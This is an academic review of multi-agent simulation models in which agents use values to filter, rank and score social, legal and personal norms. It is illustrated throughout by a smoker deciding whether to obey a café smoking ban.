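BanBar, a model that Di Tosto and Dignum built within the project, gives individual agents values. Each agent also has four drives: a need for nicotine, a tolerance for other people's smoke, a need to belong, and a need for comfort. A drive that is out of balance makes the agent act, but satisfying one drive often upsets another. For example, a smoker who goes outside avoids complaints but is less comfortable there. The agent has four values (health, hedonism, individualism and equality) and settles such trade-offs by picking the action that promotes the more important ones. A norm filter needs values to select among candidates in this way, but the candidates in BanBar come from needs rather than norms. According to SEMIRA, reasoning about norms would still have to be added to the drives and values.

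The word "filter" appears in Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, where values filter actions. Each of Schwartz's ten values gets an importance between 0 and 100 and a tank whose level shows how well the agent has satisfied it lately. Every tank loses 5 points per time step, and an action that promotes a value refills its tank. The agent compares:

```
priority = (importance − level) / importance × 100
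```

Suppose an agent gives universalism an importance of 70 and power an importance of 30, with levels of 56 and 15. The priorities are 20 and 50, so the agent looks for something that promotes power, even though power is less important to it overall. (The paper's selection formula picks the lowest priority, but the text describes picking the highest, which is the only version that makes sense.) Because the tanks leak, no action satisfies a value for good, which makes them a numerical version of an ideal without an end state.

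The agent then keeps only the actions that promote the value with the highest priority. Heidari and colleagues call this "value-based filtering". Several actions usually remain, and the agent then uses goals, social norms or other criteria to choose between them. Heidari and colleagues mention that values could also prioritise between goals and norms, but their framework concentrates on actions and does not filter the norms themselves.

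### The filter on norms, step by step

Moving this filter to an earlier point in the BDI loop, and applying it to norms instead of actions, gives the following procedure:

```
applicable := norms in B whose attributes and condition fit the situation
candidates := {}
for each norm n in applicable
    served := values that complying with n promotes
    harmed := values that complying with n demotes
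    if served is not empty
       and no value in harmed ranks above the top value in served
           add "comply with n" to candidates
D := options(B, I) ∪ candidates
I := filter(B, D, I)
```

The last line is the standard BDI filter, so the agent may still choose one of its ordinary desires over a norm that passes the value test.

Comparing a norm's best effect on the agent's values with its worst, as the test above does, is a design choice. A stricter agent could reject every norm that harms any of its values, but it would reject almost all norms, because promoting one value so often demotes its opposite on Schwartz's circle. Accepting every norm that serves some value would mean accepting almost all of them.

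In the café, the smoker's beliefs make all three norms applicable: he is inside, his friends are smoking, and his resolution has no conditions. Say he has three values, health, loyalty and pleasure. The next step is to look up what complying with each norm does to them:

| Norm | Serves | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Law: don't smoke in the café | health | pleasure |
| Friends: smoke along | loyalty, pleasure | health |
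| Resolution: don't smoke at all | health | pleasure |

The table does not count the law as harming loyalty, although in this case obeying it means letting his friends down. The law applies just as much when he sits there alone, and then it has nothing to do with loyalty. If the table counted a clash with another norm as a harm, it would already contain a judgement about the conflict.

If he ranks health first, then loyalty, then pleasure, the law and his resolution both pass the filter because health outranks pleasure. His friends' norm fails because it promotes loyalty at the expense of health, which he ranks higher. The two remaining norms require the same thing, so he no longer has a conflict. His friends may still tease him, and he may mind, but he no longer thinks he should smoke with them.

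If he instead ranks pleasure first, then loyalty, then health, only the friends' norm passes the filter. The craving was already among his desires, so he now has two reasons to smoke. The fine could still stop him, because he believes it is a likely consequence and may have an ordinary desire to keep his money.

An agent would not need to run this filter every evening. Heidari and colleagues point out that values usually play an explicit role only in large decisions, such as changing jobs, while goals and norms govern daily life. Smoking one cigarette is a small decision, so a plausible smoker would run the filter when the city announces the ban or when he makes his resolution, and store the result until something relevant changes.

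### Why the surviving norms still need a ranking

Now suppose the smoker ranks loyalty first, then health, then pleasure. The law and the resolution both pass the filter because health outranks pleasure. The friends' norm also passes because loyalty outranks health. All three become candidate goals, but he can't comply with all of them at the table.

The procedure is working correctly, but it examines one norm at a time and compares the values within that norm, so it doesn't detect when one norm requires what another forbids. Filtering determines whether each norm may become a goal, and ranking then determines which of the surviving norms takes priority when the agent can't satisfy them all.

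Three values can be ordered in six ways, and under the test above only this order lets a conflict through. Under the looser test, where serving any value is enough, all six would. A strict filter therefore leaves fewer conflicts for the ranking to resolve, but it does so by discarding norms, including some that the agent could have followed with little sacrifice.

The loyal smoker could rank the norms that pass the filter by the highest value each serves. His friends' norm then comes first, and the law and his resolution tie because both serve health. If his friends agree to step outside, he breaks only his resolution. If it is raining and they refuse to move, he smokes at the table. Dechesne and Dignum's smoking-ban model instead ranks whole kinds of norm, and other models add up numerical scores.

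Ranking all applicable norms and following the top one cannot replace the filter, because some norm will rank first even when none deserves to be followed. When the smoker who puts pleasure first sits alone in the café, only the law and his resolution apply. He sees no point in either, but ranking would make one of them his goal.

The characters in SEMIRA's virtual bar rank goals and norms without a value filter. Each compares the strength of his goal to smoke with the "salience" of the no-smoking norm, or how important he perceives it to be. An elderly man in the background smoked throughout the scene when the experimenters set the salience low, but not when they set it high. Another character smoked even at high salience because his goal to smoke was stronger. In a companion model, salience depends on factors such as how many others comply and what messages they send, so every agent has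 less reason to follow the norm if people start ignoring it. Other people's noncompliance wouldn't sway a smoker who accepts the ban for the sake of the staff's health.

Values can also influence which plan an agent chooses after the ranking. *Evaluative Cognition* distinguishes their role in selecting goals from their role in choosing plans, although it uses "values" to mean the assessments an agent attaches to states of affairs, not ideals like health. The distinction also applies to ideals. Once the loyal smoker has decided to smoke with his friends, his concern for health can still make him prefer to smoke on the pavement rather than at the table.

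### Goals that come from a threatened value

A value filter operates only when a norm applies, but in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, values can lead to goals without a norm. Their agent stores each value with its importance *r*, the degree *d* to which society shares it, and a set of violation conditions. When the agent believes that one of these conditions holds, the value is "at stake", and the agent adopts a moral goal to re-establish it.

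In one example, Max, a character borrowed from an animated film, sees a robber attack an old lady for her necklace. The robbery puts his value of honesty at stake, so he adopts the goal of restoring it, even without a norm that requires him to, and stops the robber.

The moral goal then competes with Max's other goals. For each plan, he estimates the emotions it would bring, where *P* is the plan's chance of success and *E* its cost:

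```
joy           = P × importance of the personal goals it achieves / E
distress      = P × importance of the personal goals it blocks / E
pride         = P × (r + d) of the values it re-establishes / E
self-reproach = P × (r + d) of the values it threatens / E

utility = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)
```

Max also wants a chocolate candy that belongs to his friend Mary. He can steal it, which threatens honesty, or ask for it, which is less likely to work. Battaglino and colleagues describe the choice in words. With illustrative numbers (a 90% chance of success for stealing, 50% for asking, and a cost of 1 for both), it works out as follows:

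| Importance of the candy | *r* + *d* for honesty | Utility of stealing | Utility of asking | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.36 | 0.40 | asks |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.40 | steals |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.62 | 1.50 | steals |

In the last row, Max takes honesty seriously but steals anyway because he wants the chocolate so badly. Battaglino and colleagues want this result because they aim to simulate believable characters rather than ideal ones.

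Some of the formulas look wrong, however. They divide self-reproach by the effort the plan takes. If the theft in the first row took twice the effort, its utility would rise from −0.36 to −0.18, so Max would prefer a laborious theft to an easy one. Self-reproach also shrinks as the chance of success falls, although a thief who will probably fail seems to have just as much reason to feel bad. Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model, and they say the equations still need testing.

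These problems don't undermine the idea of a value at stake, which covers a case that the filter misses. In the café, the law as it applies to the smoker concerns only his own cigarette. Once he has complied, the filter gives him no further goal, although the staff are still breathing his friends' smoke. A smoker modelled as Battaglino and colleagues propose could treat smoke near the staff as a violation condition for health, and adopt the goal of getting his friends to go outside. The model also generates pride, reproach and other emotions about what people have done, which is useful for a virtual character.

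The model has no separate place for norms, because the agent's mind consists of beliefs, goals, values, values at stake and emotions. A new law can affect what the agent does only if someone turns it into a goal, a belief about consequences, or another violation condition. The filter instead evaluates the law as it stands, and can evaluate the friends' norm and the resolution in the same way. It also runs before planning, so the agent doesn't have to make plans for norms it rejects.

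A value with a violation condition resembles a maintenance goal. An agent can treat the value as such a goal and still use it to judge norms. Goals from threatened values could then enter *D* alongside the norms that passed the filter.

### Values as permanent goals

Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, go further and represent every value by a goal that depends on the context. For example, the goal for gender equality is equal pay and promotion for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of chores at home. A human designer decides what each value means in each context, and different agents can have different goals for the same value.

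The agent measures how far the world satisfies each of these goals and acts when satisfaction falls below a threshold. For example, Montes and colleagues propose measuring equality in the distribution of wealth with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has everything. If satisfaction is 1 minus the index, an agent with a threshold of 0.7 acts when the index exceeds 0.3. An agent that cares less about equality might have a threshold of 0.4 and tolerate an index of up to 0.6.

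A longer position paper with the same title, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, adds that such goals are permanent, because the next change may undo a good state once it is reached. It also gives the example of people asked why they paid for their groceries. Most would answer that it was the right thing to do, and very few would explain that shoplifting might spread until society fell into anarchy and put their own lives at risk. This is very close to Miceli and Castelfranchi's idea of an evaluation without a goal. But they treat the missing goal as part of what makes something a value, whereas Montes and colleagues put a goal back so that a program has something to compute.

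Psychology gives some support to the view that values are goals. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, reports that most psychologists are interested in values as broad motivational goals or guiding principles. A goal that is permanent and comes in degrees is also close to an ideal. The remaining dispute is whether a value can prompt action by itself. An agent with equality as a goal will act to reduce inequality when an inequality index gets too high, while an agent that holds equality only as an ideal waits until there is a norm or desire to judge.

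The two approaches also evaluate norms differently. For Montes and colleagues, a norm makes some outcomes more likely through rewards and punishments, and it is aligned with a value to the extent that these outcomes satisfy the value's goal. The agent measures this alignment by formal analysis or simulation. In the café, it would compare how much smoke the staff breathe with and without the ban. If hardly anyone obeys the ban, the results are almost the same, and the ban gets a poor score. The filter instead evaluates how complying with the ban would affect health, so an ignored ban passes as easily as one that people obey.

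Looking at outcomes is better than the filter for deciding which norms a group should have. Montes and colleagues want agents to decide this by proposing norms, negotiating over them and adopting the ones that best fit their values. The filter can't do this, because it only accepts or rejects existing norms.

Montes and colleagues' approach is less useful to an agent that has to decide right away whether to follow a norm. They acknowledge that the group may settle on a norm that conflicts with some members' values, and those members then have to decide whether to comply. The 2023 paper mentions this decision as something value-aware agents could make, but doesn't say how. It also treats norms as belonging to the whole society, which excludes personal norms like the smoker's resolution. The filter handles both compliance decisions and personal norms. Looking up which values a norm serves and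 harms also takes much less computation than simulating a society with and without the norm, although someone has to write the table of those values first.

### Is the filter just a preference order under another name?

A sceptic could object that values add nothing to an order over norms. A designer can directly specify that the loyal smoker puts his friends' norm above the law. Saying that he does so "because of loyalty" explains little if the designer ranked loyalty first to get this result. Some definitions of value make the objection more plausible. The sociologist Kimball Young, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, defined a value in 1949 as ideas and attitudes that give "a scale of preference or priority to motives and goals". BanBar's values are dispositions to choose one state of the world over another, which are hard to tell apart from preferences.

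The objection is correct for a single decision, because a list of preferences can always reproduce what the filter accepts. The two approaches differ when the same few values have to account for many norms. Three norms can pass or fail in eight combinations, and a designer who decides norm by norm can produce any of them. With the café table, the six possible orders of health, loyalty and pleasure produce only three: the law and the resolution pass, the friends' norm alone passes, or all of them pass. No order accepts the law and rejects the resolution, because both serve health and harm pleasure. If a real smoker does so, the model is wrong about him. A list of preferences could never be wrong in this way, because it implies nothing about how his attitudes to different norms are related.

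Schwartz's circle further restricts the importance an agent can give each value. Heidari and colleagues require that the importances of two neighbouring values differ by at most 20 points, and that those of two opposite values add up to between 90 and 110, provided the agent holds both. An agent that holds the opposite values universalism and power, and gives universalism 70, must therefore give power between 20 and 40, so a designer can't create an agent that values both highly.

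Values also need to be stable for this to work. Otherwise, the designer could explain any surprising choice by saying the agent's values had changed. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, report as a main insight that values serve as a static component of their agents' behaviour and norms as a dynamic one. This finding is about simulated agents and doesn't prove that people's values never change. Even in a model, "stable" has to refer to the underlying weights of the values. In Heidari and colleagues' tanks, the importance of each value is fixed, but the value with the highest priority can change from one step to the next.

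The weakest part of the reply is the table that links norms to values. If the smoker accepts the law and ignores his resolution, a designer can make the model fit by adding "respect for the law" as a fourth value and listing it under the law. With enough such additions the table can fit any behaviour, so the sceptic's objection holds again. People also disagree about what serves a value. Heidari and colleagues describe two people who care equally about the environment. One buys an electric car because it has lower emissions, while the other takes public transport because he or she thinks the chemicals in the batteries make electric cars worse than petrol cars. A norm that requires people to drive electric cars would pass the first person's filter and fail the second's, although their values are the same. Values therefore constrain the model only if the designer fixes both the list of values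 and the table before looking at what the agents, or the people they stand for, do.

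## Ranking legal, social and private norms in the smoking-ban model

The smoking-ban model of Dechesne and Dignum attaches values to kinds of norm. An agent that values compliance follows legal norms, one that values conformity follows social norms, and one that values consistency follows its own personal norms, which Dechesne and Dignum call "private". The content of the norm doesn't matter, so an agent that values compliance would obey a law requiring smoking as well as one banning it. The model therefore doesn't need a table of which values each norm serves. A filter that judges norms by their content does need one, and a designer can keep adjusting that table until it fits any behaviour.

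The model first appeared in 2011 as a two-page abstract. In 2013, Dechesne and Dignum published a longer article with Gennaro Di Tosto and Frank Dignum. It presents two simulations and discusses the challenge of modelling sanctions.

A model that ranks kinds of norm can represent a smoker who accepts the ban but ignores his own resolution to quit, as someone who ranks legal norms above personal ones. Neither the filter based on health, loyalty and pleasure nor BOID's agent types could represent such a smoker.

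### The six orders

Legal, social and private norms can be ranked in six ways. Dechesne and Dignum give each ranking a label, which they call tentative, and treat the ranking as part of an agent's personality.

They don't spell out how an agent uses its ranking of norms to choose an action. In one simple procedure, the agent starts with the highest-ranked kind of norm and keeps only the actions that comply with it. It then does the same with the second and third kinds, skipping any kind that none of the remaining actions would satisfy. The table applies this procedure to the smoker in the café, with L for legal, S for social and P for personal norms. It assumes that his friends would take his leaving as a refusal, so going home is no better than staying without a cigarette.

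| Order | Label | If the friends will step outside | If they insist on staying inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| L > S > P | authoritarian | smokes outside | doesn't smoke |
| L > P > S | absolutist | doesn't smoke | doesn't smoke |
| S > L > P | collectivist | smokes outside | smokes at the table |
| S > P > L | relativist | smokes outside | smokes at the table |
| P > L > S | individualist | doesn't smoke | doesn't smoke |
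| P > S > L | anarchist | doesn't smoke | doesn't smoke |

The anarchist never breaks the law here because his own resolution happens to require the same thing. The labels therefore describe dispositions, and an observer in the café couldn't tell this anarchist from an absolutist.

The lower ranks matter only when the top-ranked norm permits several actions. The authoritarian and the absolutist both first rule out smoking at the table, and they act differently only when the pavement becomes an option. The individualist and the anarchist act alike in both columns, but they would differ if the smoker had no personal norm about smoking. In that case, if the smoker's friends refused to move, the individualist would obey the law and the anarchist would smoke with them.

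Reversing an order gives its opposite, so authoritarian is the opposite of anarchist, collectivist of individualist, and absolutist of relativist. Dechesne and Dignum treat these pairs as three dimensions of character and say that the dimensions may not be independent. The orders support this. Swapping two neighbouring items at a time leads from authoritarian through absolutist, individualist, anarchist, relativist and collectivist back to authoritarian. An agent that changes this way must pass through two other types to get from authoritarian to anarchist, so a change on one dimension brings changes on the others.

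### The café before and after the ban

The simulation simplifies the model by counting only the top item in each agent's ranking. This leaves three types of agent. Lawful agents do whatever the law prescribes, social agents do what most of the people around them prefer, and private agents do what they themselves judge right. The program also randomly gives each agent a private attitude for or against smoking, with a 50% chance of each. Neither the attitude nor the type changes during a run.

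An agent guided by only one kind of norm never faces a conflict between kinds, because its type filters out the other two and leaves nothing to rank.

The law applies to the whole society, but the social norm depends on who is in the café at the moment. Everyone who enters or leaves can therefore change the norm for the social agents who stay, and according to Dechesne and Dignum this gives the simulation its particular dynamics. They ran it before and after a smoking ban with twelve mixes of agents:

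| Make-up of the population | Mixes (% lawful / social / private) | Reported effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful majority | 60/30/10, 60/20/20, 70/20/10, 100/0/0 | more clients |
| Social majority | 30/60/10, 20/60/20, 20/70/10, 0/100/0 | usually fewer clients |
| No majority | 50/30/20, 30/50/20, 50/50/0 | no general pattern stated |
| Private agents only | 0/0/100 | no general pattern stated |

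Dechesne and Dignum attribute the gain in lawful societies to the non-smokers, who are more inclined to go to a café when they can be sure it is smoke-free. Where most agents are social, the non-smokers leave because the smoke bothers them, and the lawful agents leave because they are uncomfortable that nobody upholds the law.

A café with ten guests shows why a majority matters. Suppose that most guests accept smoking before the ban, and that six of them are lawful, three are social and one is a private agent who likes to smoke. When the ban arrives, the six lawful guests turn against smoking and form a majority. The three social guests follow them, and only the private smoker still disagrees. If instead two guests are lawful and seven are social, only the two lawful guests turn against smoking. The social guests still see a majority in favour of smoking and carry on as before. The two lawful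 guests then leave, so nobody in the café objects to smoking and the custom is more secure than it was before the ban.

This reasoning explains the lawful agents' departure better than the non-smokers'. If smoke keeps non-smokers away, it did so before the ban too, so it can't by itself explain why the number of clients fell afterwards. The ban must also affect non-smokers, perhaps by leading them to go to the café expecting clean air and leave when they don't find it. In the population made up only of social agents, nobody responds to the law directly, so any change must come from who happens to be in the café.

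The gain in lawful societies is close to an assumption of the model, since lawful agents obey by definition, and Dechesne and Dignum say that this result "can be expected". The loss of clients in social societies is more interesting, and the field experiment in *Aspirational Laws in Action* gives it some support. In the bar it studied, non-smoking customers left earlier, consumed less and tipped less under the unenforced ban than when smoking was allowed, even though there was less smoke in the air. So a café can lose customers when a ban is ignored. But the customers who reacted were non-smokers who had not minded the smoke while it was legal, which means that the law changed their attitude, whereas attitudes in the simulation are fixed.

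In the 2013 article, Dechesne and Dignum counted how many agents supported permission to smoke in cafés, not how many actually smoked. Some agents still accepted smoking after the ban, which the article attributes to the moment of transition, when there were still smokers in the café. A guest can oppose smoking in cafés and still light a cigarette, like the smoker who keeps breaking his resolution, and the simulation would record only the guest's opinion.

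### From national culture to a mix of agents

The model represents a society's culture as the proportion of each type of agent. To find realistic proportions, Dechesne and Dignum drew on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored national cultures on a few dimensions. These include individualism versus collectivism, power distance (how far people accept hierarchy), and whether a culture is "masculine", favouring competition, or "feminine", favouring cooperation.

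The idea was to translate a country's known scores into a mix of agents, simulate the ban with that mix, and compare the outcome with what happened in the country. A match would support the model. In one example from Dechesne and Dignum, a highly individualist society with little hierarchy has a large share of P > S > L agents, the type they call anarchist. This makes sense because individualism ranks personal norms above social ones, and a dislike of hierarchy moves the law down the ranking.

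Other combinations are harder to translate into a ranking. In a society that is both individualist and hierarchical, personal and legal norms should both rank above social ones, but the two scores don't determine whether personal or legal norms come first. Such a society could consist of absolutists, individualists or some mixture, and the simulation would give different results for the same culture depending on which was chosen.

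A similar difficulty arises in the 2013 article with Schwartz, who describes cultures by three oppositions, separate from his ten personal values. A preference for social norms could correspond to embeddedness (as opposed to autonomy), one for legal norms to hierarchy (as opposed to egalitarianism), and one for personal norms to mastery (as opposed to harmony). But Dechesne and Dignum point out that if these oppositions are independent dimensions, it isn't clear how to rank them. A culture could score high on all three, whereas the model requires one kind of norm to come first and another last.

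Dechesne and Dignum tried to check the model against the smoking bans in Ireland and the Netherlands, but found no clear picture because the laws differed. Ireland banned smoking in cafés completely, while the Dutch law let cafés set up separate smoking areas without service. If the Irish complied more, the reason could be their culture or the stricter law. *Social Acceptance of Smoking Restrictions During 10 Years of Policy Implementation* (Hummel, Willemsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Netherlands introduced restrictions, reversed them and later enacted them again. The Dutch case therefore has no single before and after to compare. The test would have been weak even with identical laws, because comparing two countries can't show which of several cultural dimensions made the difference.

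Drawing on the model, Dechesne and Dignum also suggest that a society that prefers social norms will respond better to a policy that spreads by word of mouth, and one that prefers legal norms will respond better to legislation. They present this as a contribution to Value Sensitive Design, an approach in which designers make social values explicit and link them to their design choices. The suggestion is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it, because it includes only a ban introduced by law.

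### What the smoking bans showed in three countries

The SEMIRA project, which funded part of this work, aimed to help governments prepare new regulations for different cultures, according to its *Project's description*. Some of SEMIRA's survey data from Italy, Portugal and the Netherlands are hard to reconcile with a fixed share of lawful agents.

Italy restricted smoking in other sectors well before it banned smoking in bars, but few people followed those laws at first. SEMIRA reports that Italians obeyed the later bar ban quite strictly and then began to follow the older restrictions too. A lawful agent would have obeyed all of these laws from the start. The model could explain the change only through its social agents, by assuming that the bar ban created a non-smoking majority in one place and that its norm spread to others. The simulation doesn't allow for this spread, because a social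 norm exists only among the people in one café.

In the Netherlands, the ban on smoking in bars produced a significant backlash against the existing workplace ban. None of the model's three agent types can show this backlash, because lawful agents accept every law, private agents ignore all laws, and social agents follow the people around them. To turn against one law because of another, an agent would need a reason to object to being told what to do, such as a value of autonomy, and the model has no way for a law to conflict with such a value.

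Beliefs about health don't explain the differences between the countries either. The Dutch were slightly more aware of the dangers of passive smoking than the Italians and Portuguese, yet Dutch smokers were the most likely to expose others to smoke at home. This is some reason to separate beliefs from values, since people who know smoke is harmful can still rank comfort or freedom above health.

Strong support for the ban increased in all three countries after it came into force. The International Tobacco Control project, which covers the Netherlands but not Italy or Portugal, found growing support even among smokers, although the increase was smaller for bars than for restaurants, and especially small for Dutch bars. The model allows for such an increase because lawful agents start to favour the ban once it becomes law. But people's private attitudes may also have changed because they found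 they liked smoke-free bars. The surveys can't separate these explanations, and the simulation allows only the first.

### Sanctions and the question of who pays

If agents only rank kinds of norm, a fine can't change what they do. Lawful agents obey the law whether or not there is a penalty, while social and private agents ignore both the law and its penalties. Real fines exist mainly to influence people who wouldn't otherwise obey.

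Agents could instead treat a fine as a cost to weigh against their preferred norm. A private agent who wants to smoke might then refrain because €100 is too much for a cigarette. This would make the model more realistic, but it would weaken the link between an agent's type and its behaviour, since a private agent who fears the fine would behave just like a lawful one. The designer would also have to decide how much weight a fine has relative to consistency or conformity, which a ranking alone does not determine.

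The Dutch ban raises a different problem because it fined the employer when customers smoked. In ADICO terms, the "aim" applies to the customer and the "or else" to the employer, so a purely self-interested customer has no reason to care about the fine. The 2013 article connects this with Dutch culture, which Hofstede scores as both feminine and highly individualist. The law relied on customers being cooperative enough to put out their cigarettes for the owner's sake, and the resistance to it reflected their individualism.

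This explanation is a little too flexible. It attributes many customers' non-compliance to their individualism, but it could have attributed compliance to their feminine culture. To predict behaviour, the model would need to specify in advance how strongly each tendency affects a customer who can see that someone else will be fined. It does, however, identify something that any model of sanctions has to represent, which is that the force of a penalty depends on the agent's values as well as the amount. A smoker who values loyalty to the café owner might fear a fine on the owner more than one on himself.

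### Why an order without weights is too coarse

The order L > S > P can describe either a person who considers only the law or one who cares about all three kinds of norm almost equally. The 2013 article acknowledges this limitation and suggests that weights could refine the model.

Take two smokers with this order. The first gives legal, social and personal norms weights of 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Both have a personal rule never to turn down a friend's cigarette, and a friend offers them one in the café. The law tells them not to smoke, while the social and the personal norm tell them to accept. If they add up the weights on each side, they reach opposite decisions:

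| | Weight against smoking | Weight for smoking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First smoker | 1 | 0 | doesn't smoke |
| Second smoker | 0.34 | 0.66 | smokes |

Two lower-ranked norms can together override a higher-ranked one only if the norms have weights, because under a strict order the higher-ranked norm always prevails, no matter how many lower-ranked norms oppose it or how little the law matters to the agent.

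The second problem is that the order does not depend on what each norm requires, and weights would not solve this. An agent with L > S > P gives the same rank to a ban that protects the staff's lungs and to a rule about the size of the no-smoking sign. Many people would take the ban seriously but not the rule about the sign. Like BOID's order over components, this order also cannot resolve a conflict between two norms of the same kind, such as when one group of friends expects the smoker to smoke and another expects him not to.

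Scoring each norm by its content addresses these cases, but it requires the table that this model avoids. A designer could also combine the two approaches by adding compliance, conformity and consistency to the list of values, next to health, loyalty and pleasure. The table would then list compliance under every legal norm, conformity under every social norm and consistency under every personal norm. Adding compliance to every legal norm is a real assumption, because it also affects what the agent should do about parking, taxes and noise, whereas adding it to a single norm to rescue a failed prediction would be ad hoc. An agent that values compliance could obey a pointless law but still break it when health or loyalty was at stake.

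### What later smoking simulations changed

BanBar, the SEMIRA model with drives and values, already provides part of such a combination. Two of its four values, health and hedonism, concern the effects of smoking and determine an agent's attitude to it. The other two are individualism and equality. In SEMIRA, individualism determines how much shared ways of life affect an agent's behaviour, which resembles a preference for personal over social norms. Equality includes the tendency to comply with the rules that come with a role, which resembles a preference for or against legal norms.

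In BanBar, unlike in the 2011 café, agents can also smoke outside, and those who stay inside can reproach a smoker. The researchers compared two groups with different value orderings, each representing a culture. Everyone in a group shared the same ordering, whereas the 2011 model represents a culture by its proportions of different people. The 2011 approach seems closer to real societies, where the people in one café don't all have the same priorities.

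EMIL+, the SEMIRA model in which the salience of the ban changes with other people's behaviour, does not use a fixed rank. Its agents meet in one bar every evening and have goals to smoke, avoid smoke, socialise and respect the ban. Their own smoking also affects the ban's salience, and the general theory behind the model lists further influences, such as how often violations go unpunished and whether the punisher seems legitimate. EMIL+ could therefore reproduce the Italian sequence, in which people first ignored a law and later took it seriously, but without using values.

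A student project within SEMIRA modelled friendship groups among first-year students in a city with both smoking and non-smoking bars. An agent's satisfaction depends on how many friends it has, whether they share its smoking preference, and which bar it last visited. A dissatisfied agent can change its group or its smoking behaviour. The smoker in the café can therefore find other friends, an option the earlier models left out. This suggests that a social norm may survive because the people who dislike it have left, much as the lawful guests leave the café in the 2011 simulation.

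In *Can complaining modify a smoking environment*, Macusi and Fisscher (2013) study complaints about smoking in different kinds of bar. The background is again the Dutch reluctance to adopt a total ban. A complaint is a sanction that costs no money and needs no authority, so it can support a law that the state doesn't enforce.

The later *Improving tobacco social contagion models using agent-based simulations on networks* (2022) leaves out norms and treats smoking much like an infectious disease. Agents start, quit and relapse, partly under the influence of their contacts, and the structure of the network considerably affects how smoking spreads. Such a model may be enough to decide where in a network to intervene. But an agent that "catches" smoking can't disobey a norm, so distinguishing a ban from a custom would serve no purpose in the model.

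The most recent approach replaces the hand-written rules with generative agents, whose thoughts and conversations come from a language model. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), some agents are "norm entrepreneurs", who start with personal norms and try to spread them. A norm against smoking indoors emerged in all five runs. In one episode, Tamara, who is sensitive to second-hand smoke, sees Carlos smoking indoors and tells him about the harm. Carlos later reminds another agent, Sam, of the norm when Sam breaks it. Conflicts became much rarer as norms took hold, and the agents then talked and thought about them less.

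Tamara gives Carlos a reason that appeals to health, so the content of the norm matters here in a way it doesn't for Dechesne and Dignum's agents. A personal norm can also become a social one during a run, whereas in the 2011 simulation the kinds of norm stay separate and private attitudes never change. Five successes out of five are less impressive than they sound, though, because the agents may have been easy to persuade. Their language model learned from a great deal of text by people who already disapprove of smoking indoors. The experiment would be better evidence of how norms emerge if the agents had adopted a norm that their training gave them no reason to favour.

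## Scoring norms by the values they promote and demote

A filter that checks only which values a norm serves and which it harms can't distinguish a slight harm from a severe one. An agent can make this distinction if it has numbers for how much it cares about each value and how strongly each norm affects it. The score of a norm *n* is then:

```
score(n) = sum over all values v of  weight(v) × effect(v, n)
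```

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. An effect runs from −1, when complying with the norm completely demotes the value, to 1, when complying completely promotes it. A norm passes the filter if its score is above 0.

Whether a norm promotes or demotes a value also depends on what the norm is compared with. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) treats a norm as a change in how actions lead from one state of the world to another. A 20% income tax, for example, changes what happens when someone receives a salary. The paper defines a norm's alignment with a value relative to a second norm, based on which of the two leads to states more preferred under that value. A café smoking ban could therefore promote health compared with having no rule, but demote it compared with a ban that also covers the terrace. An agent deciding whether to comply would naturally compare following the norm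 with ignoring it.

### The café in numbers

Suppose the smoker in the café has three values: health, belonging, and lawfulness, which means obeying the law because it is the law. The effects below are invented for illustration:

| Norm | Health | Belonging | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: don't smoke in the café | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Friends: smoke along | −0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| Resolution: don't smoke at all | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |

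The resolution promotes health more than the law does because it also applies outside the café. These numbers are for complying on this particular evening, when he is with other people, so the law harms belonging. If he were sitting alone, that effect would be 0.

With weights of 0.5 for health, 0.3 for belonging and 0.2 for lawfulness, the law scores 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35. Here are the results for three smokers with different weights:

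| Smoker | Weights (health, belonging, lawfulness) | Law | Friends | Resolution | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-minded | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.30 | law and resolution |
| Sociable | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.13 | 0.44 | −0.17 | friends' norm |
| Torn | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.02 | all three |

The sociable smoker and the torn smoker rank their values in the same order, with belonging first, health second and lawfulness third. A filter that compares only the highest-ranked value a norm promotes with the highest-ranked value it demotes would pass only the friends' norm for both smokers. Scoring distinguishes them because health and lawfulness together can outweigh belonging for the torn smoker but not for the sociable one.

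All three norms pass the filter for the torn smoker, so they still need to be ranked, which can be done by their scores. The law ranks first, so he doesn't smoke at the table.

If his friends agree to step outside, he has to recalculate the scores. Smoking on the pavement breaks no law, so the effect of the friends' norm on lawfulness rises from −1 to 0, and the norm's score rises from 0.06 to 0.26. He can now follow both the law and his friends' norm and break only his resolution, which scores 0.02.

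### Values in a graded BDI agent

*Understanding the role of values and norms in practical reasoning*, by Szabo, Such and Criado, adds values to a BDI agent whose beliefs and desires come in degrees. It extends an existing architecture so that agents can reason about a society's norms in a value-aligned way (UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, *Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms*, 2020). That architecture is n-BDI, which turns a norm into a desire with a strength.

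An agent of this type consists of "contexts", which are separate stores of statements, each with its own logic. "Bridge rules" connect them by adding a statement to one context when certain statements hold in others. The basic graded agent in *g-BDI* has five contexts and six bridge rules. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, add two contexts for norms, and Szabo, Such and Criado add one for values:

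| Context | What it holds or does |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | what the agent thinks is true, and how certain it is |
| Desires | what it wants or rejects, and how strongly |
| Intentions | what it has committed to, with a degree |
| Planner | finds sequences of actions that fit the desires |
| Communication | connects the agent to its environment |
| Norm acquisition | the norms in force, whether or not they apply now |
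| Norm compliance | the norms that apply now, and the choice of which to obey |
| Values | which outcomes promote or demote which values, and by how much |

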